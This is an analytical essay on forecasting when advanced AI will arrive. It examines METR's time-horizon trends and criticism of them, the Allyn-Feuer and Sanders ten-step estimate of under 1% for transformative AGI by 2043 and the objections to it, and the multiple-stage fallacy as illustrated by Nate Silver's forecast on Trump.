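The speed-up that AI itself causes has a much shorter record. Lifland and colleagues use estimates that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical pace in November 2026 and, in one version, 1.2 times as fast in May. Kokotajlo's rule would extend a six-month record only to about May 2027, but the group's simple extrapolations reach a Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Some of those extrapolations use other series, such as Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it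 has automated, but series that describe the same company's recent months are only partly independent evidence.

Recent attempts to predict the horizon have missed in both directions. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 in case the pace had picked up. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, and she concluded that she had been much too conservative. By contrast, Greenblatt writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of little more than two hours on METR's original tasks.

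Data from inside OpenAI give another reason for caution. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated 80% horizons with figures from OpenAI's research and finds the extrapolations 33 times too long. If that figure is right, the extrapolations are about five doublings too high, which would delay every date by a year and a half at the fast rate and by almost three years at the slow one. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and correcting the starting point will not fix the forecast.

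## Checking whether the trend measures the ability being forecast

METR's time-horizon trend has been steady enough to extend, but it may not measure the ability a forecaster wants to predict. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the graph often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The graph measures success on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

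The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, called one version of this mistake the first-step fallacy. Early AI programs solved logic puzzles and played board games, and researchers treated each success as a first step on a continuous path to human intelligence. Dreyfus repeated his brother Stuart's comparison, that this was like saying a monkey that climbs a tree is making progress towards reaching the moon.

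A trend is a better guide to when an ability will arrive if the gains so far include the skills that are still needed. A monkey climbing a tree gets closer to the moon, but climbing can't take it past the treetop. A rocket's first hundred kilometres are also less than a thousandth of the distance to the moon, but by then it has carried its own fuel and burned it where there is almost no air, and the rest of the trip depends on both. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) needs research taste as well as coding skill. The coding trend is a reasonable guide to the SAR's date if successive models improve at choosing research directions about as quickly as they improve at coding, but not if coding horizons keep doubling while research taste stays the same.

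Showing that AI is currently bad at something isn't enough to support a sceptic's case, because AI may be improving at it just as quickly as at other work. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, Thomas Kwa's January 2026 note for METR, discusses METR's results for work outside software. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. METR also found similar exponential growth across these domains. If the growth rates stay equal, AI reaches any given horizon in screen work 19 to 24 months later than in software with 3.6-month doublings, or 37 to 47 months later with seven-month doublings. If screen work instead improved more slowly, the gap would keep widening and could postpone the milestone indefinitely.

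### Whether every doubling is the same size

Extending the trend to a date means counting doublings, as if each were the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, an October 2026 reanalysis by the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, casts doubt on that. They used the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that doubling a task's human time always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship:

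log-odds of success = α − β × difficulty

difficulty = f(log of human time) + adjustments for the individual task and its family

Here α is the AI model's ability, β is the same for every model, and a family is a group of related tasks. METR's assumption corresponds to making f a straight line. The fitted f is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The bent curve also predicted results left out of the fit better than the straight line did.

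Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025, the leading models crossed the flat stretch, where longer tasks are not much harder. Part of their growth in that period therefore required little improvement in ability. Growth since o3 has happened where longer tasks do get harder, so the recent speed-up is, if anything, larger in terms of difficulty than it looks on the graph. This makes the reanalysis harder to use against short timelines. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth either, since their model doesn't use release dates.

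Nobody knows the shape of f for tasks that take months. If these tasks mostly require the same skills as week-long tasks, as people who expect faster-than-exponential growth believe, f has another flat stretch and the horizon could grow very quickly there. If they require something new, f gets steeper and the horizon takes longer to double.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does, where each extra degree is the same amount of extra heat. If he is right, "AI is improving exponentially" and "AI is hitting a wall" both partly describe the chosen measure. A forecaster can still use a measure with unequal units if she can say where the milestone lies on it, but she has less reason to expect the next seven doublings to take as long as the last seven.

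### Clean tasks and messy work

Many of METR's choices affect which abilities the horizon reflects. Kwa acknowledges that he and his colleagues mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, which could bias the results even if each task is fair. Having few tasks of a given length makes this worse. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all of the two-to-four-hour tasks, but there were only six, mostly cybersecurity contests, and it suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about teaching the model to hack. A company that trained on such contests could lengthen its model's horizon without making it much better at ordinary programming.

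A computer program scores each of METR's tasks, and companies can train models on anything a program can score. Kwa writes that to avoid overstating real ability, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the companies' own training material, which is hard. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes* that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. If the same were true at every task length, a model could reach a 50% acceptance rate only on tasks where it passed the tests every time. METR adds that better instructions or human feedback might make some of the rejected work acceptable.

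METR's tasks also come with complete instructions. METR compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project, while an experienced employee can draw on past conversations and familiar code. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. None of the tasks involves going back and forth with a person. Kwa therefore thinks a three-year horizon has no single correct meaning. It could describe an AI that works for three years with a manager's usual feedback, or one that does the whole job alone.

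He also mentions a result he can't explain from SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI test that uses freelance programming jobs with real prices. The price should roughly reflect how long the work takes, but it had no correlation with a model's chance of success. On that set of tasks, how long a job takes a human may not predict how difficult it is for AI at all.

METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same curve as the 50% horizon, so a model's 80% horizon can shorten when the model improves at tasks it rarely solves. This weakens the case for using the 80% series to check the 50% series. Kwa still stands by the paper's long-run slope.

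Kinniment and colleagues tested something closer to research taste in METR's November 2026 update. As Newsroom America reports, they asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer quickly, and judging whether a research direction was good takes longer than that.

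This is the most direct evidence for the tree, although it comes from a single date. Designs could also go from hopeless to nearly useful while still scoring zero. METR could learn much more by giving the same assignment to models from 2024, 2025 and 2027, mixing in designs by junior researchers, and having staff grade all the designs without knowing who wrote them.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

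Naam compares benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For the benchmark side, he takes a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, and converts it into an equivalent METR horizon. For the most capable AI as of September 1, the conversion gives 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimate is 33 times the internal horizon for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

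METR gives every model the same tasks and no help, whereas the internal figures concern work that employees needed done. Naam takes Google's figures from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a company post. Data from real work avoid METR's artificial tasks, but employees choose what to delegate and may hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026). An internal horizon depends heavily on whether these tasks count as successes.

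An 80% horizon of 12 minutes could be reconciled with *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), in which OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". The company meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent with a 12-minute horizon could finish some two-day tasks while failing at most of them. If its 50% horizon is five times as long as its 80% horizon, METR's type of curve gives an 8% chance of success on a task of two working days. If it is fourteen times as long, the chance is 29%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) makes a more modest claim. It found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, and people were still involved where AI had automated parts of it.

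The first of Naam's three objections to his own argument is that ECI may not be the ideal measure, and the choice does seem to matter a lot. Todd's figures gave Claude Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of one hour in February 2026. Extending that to September gives about two hours with seven-month doublings and just under four with 3.6-month doublings. That is 10 to 19 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, far below 133 times. If METR's human times were too long by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the ratio would still be at least four. ErnestScribbler also found that counting failed human attempts would lengthen METR's horizons by 28% to 47%, which would raise the ratio.

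Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Such a lead would affect when the first SAR is built, but it would not explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam calculated each by comparing a company's internal figure with the benchmark estimate for a matching model.

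The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Some real assignments have contradictory instructions or depend on data that nobody has, and a person would fail at them too. Suppose a fixed share of tasks at every length is impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the AI must then succeed at more than 80% of the possible ones, which it can do only on shorter tasks. The table shows how much this shortens the measured horizons. The lower figure in each range assumes that the 50% horizon on possible tasks is five times the 80% horizon, and the higher figure assumes fourteen times.

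| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of | 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.4 to 1.7 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| 10% | 2.2 to 3.7 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| 15% | 5 to 14 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| 20% | no 80% horizon left | 1.8 to 2.6 |

A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain much of Naam's gap. Comparing horizons at 50% success would test this, because impossible tasks should have little effect at that level. If the gap at 50% is also around thirtyfold, impossible tasks don't explain it.

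Impossible tasks cannot easily explain the slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's internal horizon between June and October. If their share is constant, they shorten the horizon by about the same factor each month and don't change its growth rate. Either employees were delegating harder work, or models were improving less at real research than on benchmarks. The second possibility would be serious evidence for the tree, but four months is a short record. OpenAI's September post also described agents taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often.

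### A 2025 critique and its correction

Some earlier doubts about the trend's relevance can now be checked against newer evidence. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a post from 2025, welcomed METR's graph but objected to using it as support for superintelligence before 2030. The post argued that a person takes between a month and the length of a PhD to invent an important idea, so METR's trend line pointed to human-level AI between about 2030 and 2040. Forecasting an earlier date required the further assumption that AI would speed up AI research. The post called this circular because it assumes that rapid trial and error with current methods leads to AGI.

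The post's writer also questioned which systems belonged on the graph. Around 2023, ordinary language models seemed to have stalled at tasks of a few minutes, and later growth came from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Programs that beat people at chess and Go would have flattened the line if METR had included them, though the writer conceded there were principled reasons to leave them out.

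One commenter replied that AI could speed up AI research by doing the many tasks that take less than a month, even if people still had to supply the important ideas. This is a good reason to treat the trend as more relevant to an Automated Coder than to AGI. Another commenter asked what would change the writer's mind, and the writer's answer included new insights from language models and METR's results holding up.

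In 2026 the writer added a note to the top of the post saying "It looks like I was wrong!" That year METR's measured horizons kept growing quickly, and AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. The proofs count against the idea that current methods can only recombine what people already know. They are better evidence that current methods can lead to AGI than another doubling of the coding horizon would be, because sceptics had listed producing new mathematics among the missing abilities. But a computer can check a proof, so the proofs provide much less evidence about work in which nobody can check the answer quickly. The post is also still right that the graph alone doesn't give a date for AGI.

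### Questions to ask about a trend

These questions apply equally to data that seem to show AI falling short.

- Who chose the tasks, and why those? Similar growth on tasks that several groups chose separately is worth more than extra tasks from one group.
- Does a program decide what counts as success? If so, someone who would have to use the work should judge a sample of it.
- What success rate does the milestone require? Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR's whole enlarged set, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.
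- How messy is the real work? A forecaster should compare the test with the job for missing context, changing goals and the need to deal with other people, and check whether newer models handle these better.
- Does an independent measure grow at a similar rate? Different levels may only shift the date by a fixed amount. If the growth rates differ and nobody knows which measure tracks the milestone, it makes sense to run the forecast with each and give both results some weight.

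## Multiplying the probabilities of required steps

Forecasters often use multi-step arguments for milestones that also need robots, factories and political calm, because a trend in computer work alone can't show when those milestones will be reached. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is an unusually detailed example. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They entered the paper in a contest run by Open Philanthropy and estimated the probability at 0.4%.

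That number is low partly because the contest defined transformative AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the cost at $25 an hour and included physical work, so their milestone is closer to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than to "transformative AI" in the usual sense. An AI that outperformed every scientist but cost $1,000 an hour would not count, nor would a cheap one that couldn't do physical work.

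They still expected "stunning advancements" within twenty years and gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100. Sanders thought AGI in a looser sense was much more likely by 2043, and his quick guess for transformative AGI by 2053 was 3%.

### The ten steps

Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it succeed.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
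| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| They massively expand production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
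| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The conditions substantially affect some of these numbers. If cheap AGI were close, investors would build chip factories and power plants much faster than they do now, and without that assumption the 46% would be far lower. In the paper's estimates, such a world would also face more risk from war and regulation.

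The last five probabilities concern whether transformative AGI is delayed past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, for example, gave a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 but only a 30% chance that war would cause such a delay.

### Why three steps scored lowest

The 16% probability for cheap inference (running a trained model) starts from an estimate of how much the brain computes. The paper assumes about a million operations a second for each synapse, a connection between brain cells. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the total is 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which the paper uses as the middle of its range for early AGI, 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵.

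To reach $25 an hour, hardware and software together had to become at least 100,000 times more cost-efficient, which implies a 2023 price of about $2.5 million an hour. They imagined a future chip 100 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time. Software would have to provide the remaining factor of 1,000 by needing much less computation than the brain, and they put the chance of that at roughly one in five.

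The 40% for fast learning reflects the limited time available. If AGI arrived in 2038, developers would have only about four years to train it for nearly every job, while people often need much longer to master one. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, learned quickly because a computer could simulate the board and work out who had won. Simulators for self-driving cars are imperfect, though, and mistakes on real roads are expensive, so companies have to pay for fleets and human supervisors. Sanders added that he struggled to imagine thousands of copies of an AI learning to be swimming instructors by practising on children.

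The 46% for chips and power reflects how much computation training might take. Sanders mentioned a range of 3 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10³⁵ operations for an early AGI. A million chips, each about a hundred times as fast as an H100, would need around a year to reach the bottom of that range and 100,000 years to reach the top. He also pointed out that only an AGI's weaker predecessors, not the AGI itself, can help build the factories needed to train it.

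### How far the result moves

| Change to the table | Result |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.4% |
| Cheap inference and fast learning at 90% each | 5% |
| Those two, plus chips and power, at 90% each | 10% |
| All ten steps at 90% | 35% |
| The first five steps certain, the rest unchanged | 38% |
| All ten steps at 95% | 60% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that almost any product of ten probabilities will be low, and they invited readers to try to get a product above 10%. Changing only one or two entries makes this hard to do. If ten steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 93% for the product to reach 50%. People tend to give the steps in long lists probabilities that are too low, but a forecaster could sincerely be 90% sure of each of ten requirements and still expect at least one to fail.

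The 38% chance of avoiding derailment is stranger, because even someone certain that all the technology will be ready in time has to accept a 62% chance that something derails it. Sanders explained that if transformative AGI came by 2043, he expected it to come near the end of the period, when a delay of a few years would miss the deadline. The derailment figures therefore depend on the technical steps being hard, and anyone who raises the first five probabilities should raise the last five too.

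### What the critics objected to

In the online discussion of the paper, one critic could not tell whether the 60% for algorithms referred to algorithms that would work given unlimited computing power or ones that would work in practice. Sanders replied that it meant learning nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. That answer makes the problem worse, because the next two steps also concern time and computing power, so some of the same difficulty probably lowers the product two or three times. Sanders preferred to forecast the factors separately because merging them hides the reasoning.

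The critic noticed the same overlap in the evidence. The paper cited the slow progress of self-driving cars as grounds for doubt about learning, but missing algorithms or insufficient computing power would already explain that slow progress. The cars ran on only about 10¹⁴ operations a second. If driving takes even 1% of the brain, the paper's estimate implies that a car needs 10,000 to 100,000 times that much computing power. Sanders called this a good argument and said he was open to changing his mind, though he noted that the cars still struggled with crowded car parks, heavy snow and a firefighter waving them past a burning vehicle.

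Several people doubted that every step was necessary. Better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and cheap chips can make up for wasteful algorithms. One critic compared the calculation to adding five independent quantities, each equally likely to be above or below its average. The chance that all five are above average is 1/32, or about 3%, but the chance that their total is above average is 50%. Sanders answered that his probabilities were conditional and that the inference step already covered a wide range of computing needs. The range helps within that step, but multiplying conditional probabilities still gives the probability that all ten steps happen, which equals the probability of transformative AGI only if AGI requires all ten.

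The robot step was easier to settle. An AI without a body could hire people to do physical work, but those people would still have jobs, so, as Sanders reasonably said, this isn't automating all human work. Even without this step, the estimate is only 0.7%. Another commenter cared mainly about AI capable of causing a catastrophe, which needs neither cheap robots nor a $25 hourly rate. Dropping both steps gives 4%, and dropping chips and power as well gives 9%.

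The most damaging objection concerned the last five steps, which include only events that slow AI down. A critic proposed three that might speed it up: an international race, a boom in investment, and an expensive AGI good enough at science to supply the missing breakthroughs. If each has a 5% chance of bringing the date forward to 2043 or earlier when it would otherwise be later, the overall probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it is still about 3%. The critic conceded that AI might otherwise arrive decades after 2043, which would make it harder to speed up a late arrival than to delay one that was on track. Sanders agreed that the paper had not allocated probability to such events and that including them would give much higher numbers.

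He also accepted that the 70% for wars might be too low. Much of the concern was about Taiwan, where most of the best chips were made, but a world that had massively expanded chip production would probably depend on Taiwan less.

### The disagreement underneath

Sanders eventually suggested that the main dispute was over how much AI would speed up its own development. He argued that even a fourfold increase in labour productivity might not change much if AI research depends equally on labour and on capital such as chips. In the standard economic formula for an equal split, research output grows with the square root of labour, so quadrupling labour doubles output.

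Kokotajlo's median estimate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is that AI makes coding twice as fast. METR's study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of four times. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole.

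Under the square-root rule, Greenblatt's figure would make research about 1.3 times as fast, and Anthropic's would make it twice as fast if its coding gains applied to all research labour. These are still the modest gains that Sanders expected from partial automation. But the AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress overall was 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate by November, and the critics' argument always depended on what happens as the speedup keeps growing.

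The long list of steps gave critics much more to examine than a bare forecast of "under 1%" would have. Using the paper's online calculator, one reader found that the final probability depended surprisingly heavily on the chance that AGI needs less than a thousandth of the computation attributed to the brain. People can look for evidence on that narrow question.

The list also made it easier to say in advance what would count as evidence. Sanders said that robotaxis across the United States by 2030, with few elsewhere, would fit his view. If cars could quickly learn the signs and rules of a new country by then, that would be a strong reason to expect AGI sooner.

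### The steps in late 2026

| Step | 2023 estimate | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms | 60% | Open, but much closer |
| Fast learning | 40% | Largely met where a computer can check the answer, open elsewhere |
| Cheap inference | 16% | Apparently met for a good deal of computer work, open for the rest |
| Robots | 60% | Open |
| Chips and power | 46% | Open, though AGI may need fewer chips than the authors assumed |
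| No derailment (five steps) | 38% | Open, with less time left for one |

Cheap inference now looks like the most underrated step. Companies sell subscriptions to coding agents that do some tasks that take a skilled programmer many hours. They could not do this if such work required anything close to the paper's estimate of the computation a brain performs. Finished work costs more than the attempts alone, since people still have to check the results and redo the failures. Subscription prices also provide little evidence about jobs that AI can't yet do at any price. But the brain estimate was the main reason for setting this step's probability as low as 16%, and it has held up badly.

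Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right about which parts of learning would be hard. AI has improved fastest where a computer can check its practice attempts, and it still does worse at work that calls for judgement. Learning from slow, expensive feedback is the best candidate for a step that is still as hard as they feared. None of the ten steps has clearly turned out harder than the probability they gave it implied.

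The mathematical proofs of 2026 are good evidence that the algorithms step is closer to being completed, but OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work are a reason not to count it as complete yet.

Robots are the hardest to judge, because METR's time horizons cover only computer work. In 2023 Sanders suggested a useful test, which is whether employers hire people to operate robots remotely. Plenty of intelligent people would have done this for low wages, yet employers rarely hired them, which suggests that hardware as well as software was limiting automation. If remote operators began doing ordinary cleaning, repair and warehouse work at a profit, much of the remaining problem would be software.

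Chip production depends partly on the inference step. If a human-equivalent worker needs a thousand times less computation than the authors assumed, the same number of workers needs a thousand times fewer chips of a given speed. But OpenAI's projections of its own computing budget, which Whitfill and colleagues used, show growth slowing from about 2028.

None of the five derailments has stopped AI progress since June 2023. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2043, getting this far without one raises the combined chance of avoiding them from 38% to about 45%. Earlier success on the technical steps would raise it further by leaving time to recover from a disruption. Regulation should be considered separately because governments can choose to slow AI progress at any time.

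Suppose a forecaster now gives 80% to algorithms, 70% each to learning and inference, 60% each to robots and chips, and 45% to avoiding derailment. The product is about 6%, sixteen times the original estimate. Another forecaster also gives algorithms 80%, but thinks that AI able to learn nearly any task would help solve most of what remains. She therefore gives 90% each to learning and inference, and 80% each to robots, chips and avoiding derailment, and gets 33%. Their results differ because they disagree about what would follow from having the algorithms.

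## How multiplied probabilities go wrong and when they hold

The forecasters who got 6% and 33% from the same list of requirements both multiplied correctly. They used the chain rule, which for three events is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The chain rule extends the formula for two events to three by treating A and B as one event and then adding C. It holds however strongly the events affect each other. It also works in any order, so a forecaster could start with robots and end with algorithms. Reordering would change the separate factors but should leave the product the same.

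People who object to multi-step arguments dispute the probabilities being multiplied, or whether the outcome needs every step. They usually call the problem the multiple-stage fallacy, a name that comes from an argument about an election forecast.

### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and six 50% chances multiplied together make about 1.6%.

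By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump about 75%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, used the case in a Facebook post to describe the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. Yudkowsky accepted that a low estimate in 2015 might have been reasonable, but he disagreed that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the last two.

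The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence against Silver's method than the nomination is. Things with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so one surprising result can't show that 2% was wrong. The March comparison doesn't depend on who won, although it assumes that the markets were roughly right.

*The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that Silver instead blamed presenting "subjective odds" as percentages without building a statistical model, which he had not done partly because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and offers few cases. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, mentions Silver's later view that he should have started from 10% to 12%. To reach that range with six equal stages, each stage needs a probability of about 69% instead of 50%. Adding 19 percentage points to every stage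 therefore makes the final probability about seven times as high.

Silver also warned against learning too much from one surprise. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he had criticised experts in the previous election cycle for being too sure that Herman Cain would lose. Cain dropped out a month later, and Silver thought he had "over-learned" that lesson by the time Trump ran.

### Steps that succeed together

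Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people multiply the wrong probabilities. He suspected that Silver had judged Trump's chances in the spring 2016 delegate contest by picturing him as he seemed in August 2015. The chain rule requires the probability of success at that stage given that Trump had already won the early votes.

Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, make the same criticism. Whatever helps a candidate win one stage tends to help with the next, and winning also creates momentum. They also point out that every candidate has to get attention, survive scrutiny and collect delegates, so similar reasoning would give each of the 17 original candidates about a 1.6% chance of winning. Those chances add up to 27%, although one of the candidates was almost certain to win.

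An invented example shows how large the error can be. A project needs ten steps to succeed. There is a 50% chance that the world is "easy", in which case each step succeeds with probability 0.98, and a 50% chance that it is "hard", in which case each succeeds with probability 0.4. Within either world, the steps don't affect each other. A forecaster who considers any one step on its own gives it the average, 0.69, and multiplying ten of those gives

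0.69¹⁰ ≈ 2.4%

The true probability is

0.5 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 41%

The forecaster judged every step correctly, but her answer is wrong by a factor of 17 because she used 0.69 for all ten steps. Each success is 2.45 times as likely in the easy world as in the hard one, so by Bayes' rule it should make her more confident that she is in the easy world.

| Steps that have succeeded | Chance that the world is easy | Chance that the next step succeeds |
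| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 69% |
| 1 | 71% | 81% |
| 2 | 86% | 90% |
| 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Multiplying the correct chances for all ten steps gives 41%. Almost none of that comes from the hard world, so the project's chance of success is roughly 0.82 times the chance that the world is easy. If the world had a 10% chance of being easy, the project would succeed about 8% of the time. Two people who disagree about this project would therefore learn more by discussing whether the world is easy than by going through the steps one at a time.

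In AI forecasting, an easy world might be one in which current methods can learn almost any task from modest amounts of data. Discovering that would raise the chances of both cheap inference and capable robots. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", which gives the 0.4% estimate, uses conditional probabilities, so the criticism applies to it only if it raises the later ones too little.

Success at one step can also make the next less likely, as Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* points out about election campaigns. For example, rapid progress in AI might provoke strict regulation. Multiplying unconditional probabilities would then give too high an answer.

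Even forecasters who know that each step's probability should be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding may not adjust their estimates enough. Yudkowsky argues that imagining a surprising success changes our beliefs much less than seeing one does. A forecaster can write "given that the first four steps succeed" and still estimate the fifth step's probability based on the world she originally expected.

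### Probabilities close to 1

After three successes, the correct figures in the table are all above 90%, and people are often reluctant to give probabilities that high. Yudkowsky suggests that the market price in March 2016 implied something like a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. He writes that those figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. He thinks the danger is greatest for people who have read that events given a 90% chance usually happen less than 90% of the time. They may lower every estimate as a precaution, and in a ten-step argument they would do so ten times.

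Dividing a step into smaller ones can have the same effect. A forecaster who gives a step an 80% chance and then splits it into four equal parts should give each part about 95%. If 80% also seems sensible to her for each part, the chance of the whole step drops to 41%, although she has learned nothing new. The number of stages is often arbitrary, as Scientific American says of Silver's six. At 50% each, four stages would have given Trump a 6% chance and seven a 0.8% chance. Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

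High probabilities can still be wrong, because some requirements are difficult. A forecaster who gives ten steps 97% each is claiming a 74% chance that they all succeed, and she should be able to explain why each step is so likely once the earlier ones have succeeded.

### Routes missing from the list

As critics of the 0.4% estimate pointed out, multiplying the probabilities of every step gives too low an estimate if the outcome doesn't need all of them. The sixth stage on Silver's list may have been unnecessary in this way because, according to Arbital, Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. Removing that stage would have doubled Silver's estimate to 3%, still far below the market price.

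To include the missing routes, a forecaster can use

P(outcome) = P(all steps happen) + P(some step fails) × P(outcome given that some step fails)

The formula assumes that the listed steps guarantee the outcome when they all happen. If there is a 2% chance that they all happen, and a 10% chance that the outcome happens another way when they don't, the total probability is about 12%, most of it from routes not on the list.

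Having more than one way to complete a step also raises the overall probability. Five independent steps at 50% each have about a 3% chance of all succeeding. If each step has a second, independent method that also has a 50% chance of working, each step's probability rises to 75% and the chance of all five succeeding rises to about 24%. Backup methods that depend on the same scarce chips would add much less, because a shortage would stop them all.

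Proponents of early dates can make the opposite mistake. Someone might describe ten ways AGI could arrive by 2035, give each a modest-looking 5%, and conclude that it has a 50% chance. If the correct figure for each is 2%, the total should be 20%. Adding the probabilities also requires the ten routes to be mutually exclusive, because otherwise it counts some futures more than once.

### What listing does to people's judgement

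Long lists of conditions can be especially persuasive to people who have heard of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 students whether Linda, described as an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second answer. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better on a similar version that used a rating scale, but 36% still made the mistake.

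The same psychologists also tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding a plausible cause more than tripled the estimate, even though both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

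A detailed AI scenario with many assumptions can seem more plausible than it is in the same way. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a sensible response because it forces the forecaster to notice how many things have to happen. Yudkowsky argues that forecasters can overdo this correction, and he used to call the multiple-stage fallacy the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy".

Other experiments studied "unpacking" an event, which means listing the separate ways it could occur. Tversky and Koehler (1994) found in *Support Theory* that unpacking an event raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternatives lowers it.

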